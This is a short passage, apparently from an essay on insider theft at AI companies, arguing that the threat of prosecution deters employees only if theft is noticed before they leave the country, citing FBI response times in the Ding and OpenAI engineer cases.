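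The threat of prison still works on an employee who has not yet left the country, provided someone notices the theft in time. FBI agents reached Ding and the OpenAI engineer eight or nine days after the discoveries that led the agents to them. An employee who copied a file on Friday and flew abroad on Saturday would have been out of reach in both cases.
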